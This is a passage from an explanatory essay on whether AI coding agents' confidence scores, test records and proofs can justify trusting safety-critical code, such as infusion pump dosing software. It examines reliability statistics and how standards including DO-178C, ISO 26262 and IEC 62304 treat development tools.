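Most of the reassurance in the last row comes from the initial 95% confidence that the software has no faults. Because software without faults never fails, a team with that much confidence already expects at least a 95% chance of no failure over any period. The test raises the chance of no failure over another 10n hours by only 1.4 percentage points.

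In principle, an agent's measured confidence could supply part of that starting belief. The 41% in the table is the earlier estimate of how often a high-scoring patch from GPT-5.2-Codex was correct. It is below half, even under the generous assumption that a patch that passes its tests has no faults. A better agent with a better score would give a more useful starting belief, but its developers would need a long record to justify it.

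If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that it succeeds next time as (n + 1) / (n + 2). An agent that had made 20 faultless changes to dosing code would have a 21/22 chance (about 95%) of making another. Reaching 99.99% would take nearly 10,000 faultless changes. These figures are optimistic, because the next change may differ from the earlier ones, and a change with a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years will look like a success. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the improvement wasn't dramatic.

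Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful because the manufacturer needn't justify the whole billion hours before the first release. Suppose a few early systems will run for a total of 100,000 hours in their first year. With 95% initial confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to release them, and experience from the first year would then help justify a second. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has objected to it because it exposes the first users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that acceptable if the initial risk is already tolerable, a judgment that somebody would have to defend to the pump's first patients.

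### Why a change restarts the count

Bootstrapping relies on the future resembling the past, and coding agents make it easy to change software. Suppose the pump has run for ten million hours without a failure, and an agent then tidies a few lines of the dosing code. If there is a 1% chance that the edit introduced a serious fault, the ten million hours don't reduce that chance, because the pumps were running different software.

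Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of software reliability assume a fix removes a fault and adds none. But a bad fix can make the software worse by any amount, so a team that relies on testing has to run the new version for a long time before it can trust it as much as the old one. Still, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even when some repairs are imperfect.

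The gate's record must also restart when the model or type of task changes. If the supplier replaces the model after six months, the manufacturer will have collected 250 cases at the earlier rate, enough to support a claim of about 1 in 83.

A team can sometimes keep part of its old evidence after changing the software. Partitioning separates critical code from the rest of the system so that a fault in one can't spread to the other. If the pump's screen text and its dosing code are in separate partitions, and the team has good evidence that the separation works, a change to the text needn't restart the count for dosing.

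### What proof can and cannot replace

A proof covers every input that the specification allows, so the rule of three doesn't limit it. Even a partial proof can save a great deal of testing. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combine the two. A solver proves that the program is correct in as many situations as it can, and the team tests only the rest. If the remaining situations make up a share w of real use, and the team can tolerate a failure probability of τ, the number of failure-free tests it needs is about

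3w / τ.

To show a failure probability of one in a billion per run by testing alone, a team needs three billion runs. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of real use, the team needs three million runs, and if it covers all but a millionth, 3,000.

One example is a safety monitor that always gives the right answer for inputs below 50. These make up 99.43% of inputs in the assumed pattern of use, and a single call to the solver proves the monitor correct for all of them. The solver can't handle the condition that governs the remaining inputs, so the tool tests only those. Each of these tests is worth about 176 ordinary ones, most of which would have used inputs the solver had already covered. On 126 small C programs from a verification competition, the tool gave an exact failure rate for 59. A version that kept splitting up the program without considering how much work each step would take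 gave one for 51.

The saving depends on knowing how people will use the software. If the manufacturer thinks premature babies are one patient in 1,000 but they are one in 100, w and the number of tests needed are both ten times as large as it expects. The figures for one in a billion also come from a calculation, not an experiment. The tool treats numbers as ordinary integers, so it doesn't support programs whose behaviour depends on overflow.

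Even a complete proof may contain an error, although Littlewood and Strigini expected in 1993 that better tools would greatly reduce this problem. The specification may also be wrong. If the team thinks there is a 1% chance that the pump's contract contains a serious mistake, running the prover again doesn't lower that chance. Lowering it requires other evidence, such as the clinician's list of safe doses.

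In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue for treating proof and good engineering practice as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no faults. A claim such as "we are 99% confident that this software has no faults" makes the remaining doubt explicit. They also complain that nobody collects figures on how often a supposedly proved property turns out to be false. Such figures would help an assessor decide whether 99% is reasonable, and could be compiled from faults like those Philipp found in his agents' proved code.

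### How standards handle a number that nobody can test

Certification standards mostly don't require manufacturers to measure software failure rates. DO-178C instead sets objectives for planning, requirements, code and verification, 71 for the most critical software and 26 for level D. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods didn't produce trustworthy results. IEC 61508 does highly recommend statistical testing for validating software at its top safety level, but its guidance notes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

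Littlewood and Strigini criticized the approach in DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. As they paraphrased it, aviation systems must have a very low failure probability, but no one can prove that they do, so some other, insufficient method is accepted. They acknowledged that some people called this a caricature. They also found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following its practices allowed them to claim. Meanwhile, the targets had become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor could fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier plant.

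Supporters of the standards can point to aviation's good record on verification, described earlier, but that record doesn't show which parts of the process a company could safely remove.

Regulators also judge software as part of a product. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. So an agent can't earn a general certificate for writing safe flight software. Evidence such as FORGE's proofs may help a manufacturer get a product certified, but the FAA would still have to accept the product.

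### When a tool needs qualification

DO-178C has a rule for development tools that applies naturally to agents. A team must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process the standard requires and nobody verifies its output as the standard specifies. A companion document, DO-330, explains how. The level of qualification, of which Level 1 is the strictest, depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the software is.

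| What the tool does | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software, so it could insert an error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Automates a check and lets the team skip other work as well | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Automates a check, so it could miss an error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose an aircraft supplier has an agent write level A code. If people and qualified tools verify that code as fully as they would a programmer's, the supplier can treat the agent as an untrusted author and does not need to qualify it. If the supplier wanted to skip that verification because the agent is good, it would have to qualify the agent at level 1. That means developing and testing the agent about as strictly as level A software, starting from written requirements. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for a large language model, whose behaviour comes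 from training.

A confidence gate needs qualification if a high score lets a change skip human review, probably under the second row of the table. Although the gate writes no code, it then reduces a verification process without anyone checking its output. The supplier would have to state what the gate must detect and show that it does so in actual use. The score can't serve as that evidence, because it is what the supplier has to qualify. If people still review every change and the score only sets the order, the gate replaces nothing and the rule doesn't apply.

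The same rule covers a prover such as GNATprove when its proofs replace tests or reviews. Qualifying a prover is easier because the supplier can specify what the prover should accept and reject, then test it on programs with known faults.

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety systems in road vehicles, uses the term "tool confidence level" for a rating based on how a tool is used, not on how confident the tool is. For each use, the team asks whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect one. If so, the team assesses how likely it is that something else in the process will prevent or detect the error.

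| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | Chance that the process prevents or detects it | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | 1 |
| Yes | High | 1 |
| Yes | Medium | 2 |
| Yes | Low or unknown | 3 |

A tool at tool confidence level 1 needs no qualification. An agent that writes brake software could introduce an error, so its level depends on the checks around it. With thorough independent tests and reviews, the team can justify level 1. If the team drops the reviews because the agent reports 95% confidence, mistakes are more likely to go undetected. The level may then rise to 3, which requires more evidence about the agent.

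ISO 26262 accepts "increased confidence from use" as one way to qualify a tool at tool confidence levels 2 and 3. This comes closer than anything in DO-178C to accepting a track record. The team must show that it has used the tool for the same purpose in comparable conditions and kept systematic records of its malfunctions. The argument is valid only for the version of the tool that produced the record, so a new model needs a new record here too. At tool confidence level 3, the standard recommends this method less strongly than direct validation of the tool for the two highest of its four integrity levels. A record of an agent's past scores and outcomes might contribute to such an argument, but it would be evidence about the tool in a particular use, and the car's software would still need its own verification.

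### Rules for the pump

The main software standard for the infusion pump is IEC 62304. It puts software into class A if a failure can't injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. When choosing the class, the manufacturer must assume that the probability of software failure is 1. A high confidence score, a proof or a long test therefore can't move the dose check into a lower class.

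Since its first edition in 2006, the standard has allowed a hardware risk control to lower the software's class. One example is a separate limiter that stops the motor at a safe rate. An amendment in 2015 extended this to other measures outside the software. If the limiter prevents every serious injury that the software could cause, the manufacturer may be able to justify class B. A fixed 350-unit limit wouldn't justify class B for a pump that also treats children.

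IEC 62304 does not distinguish between code written by a person and code written by an agent. For class C software, the manufacturer must document the detailed design, set acceptance criteria, test the units and the integrated software, and trace requirements to tests. It must also plan which development tools it will use and keep them under control. The standard has no counterpart to DO-330's qualification levels.

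Other rules fill part of that gap. Since February 2026, the quality rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have incorporated ISO 13485, a general standard for medical device makers. It requires a manufacturer to validate the software used in its quality system before first use and, where appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk. An agent that writes or reviews device code and a gate that decides which changes people read would probably both fall under this requirement. FDA guidance from September 2025 takes a similar approach to software for production and quality work. The manufacturer works out what could go wrong if the software failed, then chooses tests and records to match. This leaves more room for judgment than DO-178C does, but the manufacturer still has to produce the evidence, and the agent's opinion of its own work doesn't count as validation.

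### AI that writes software and AI inside the product

Most of what regulators have written about AI concerns models that run inside a product, such as software that finds tumours in scans or recognises obstacles on a runway. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers medical devices with AI functions. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance and the November 2025 proposal from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) deal mainly with AI in aviation systems and operations. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles.

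A manufacturer can't simply apply these documents to a coding agent, because the agent is used only during development and the pump runs ordinary code. If the pump contained a model that chose the dose, each patient could give it an input that nobody had tested. The National Academies explain that engineers can't easily write a formal specification for a large vision model, and that formal methods don't scale to such models, so engineers have to rely on testing. That reliance makes the billion-hour problem much harder to avoid.

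Confidence also has a different use inside a product. The National Academies give the example of a car whose vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down until it gets a better view. Here the car uses the model's uncertainty to decide how to drive, and engineers can test whether it responds safely. They still can't use a high confidence score on one image as proof that the object isn't a pedestrian.

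ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, covers both AI that operates within a safety function and AI that people use only to develop one, and it puts them in separate categories. As a technical report, it describes methods and risks but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't certify a product against it.

None of these standards and guidance documents accepts a model's confidence in its code as evidence that the code is correct. They don't forbid the manufacturer from recording confidence scores or using them to decide where reviewers should look first. To skip a review based on the scores, the manufacturer would have to qualify or validate the confidence gate as a tool, using outcomes that people had checked, and do so again whenever the model changed. For the dose check, doing the review would probably be cheaper.
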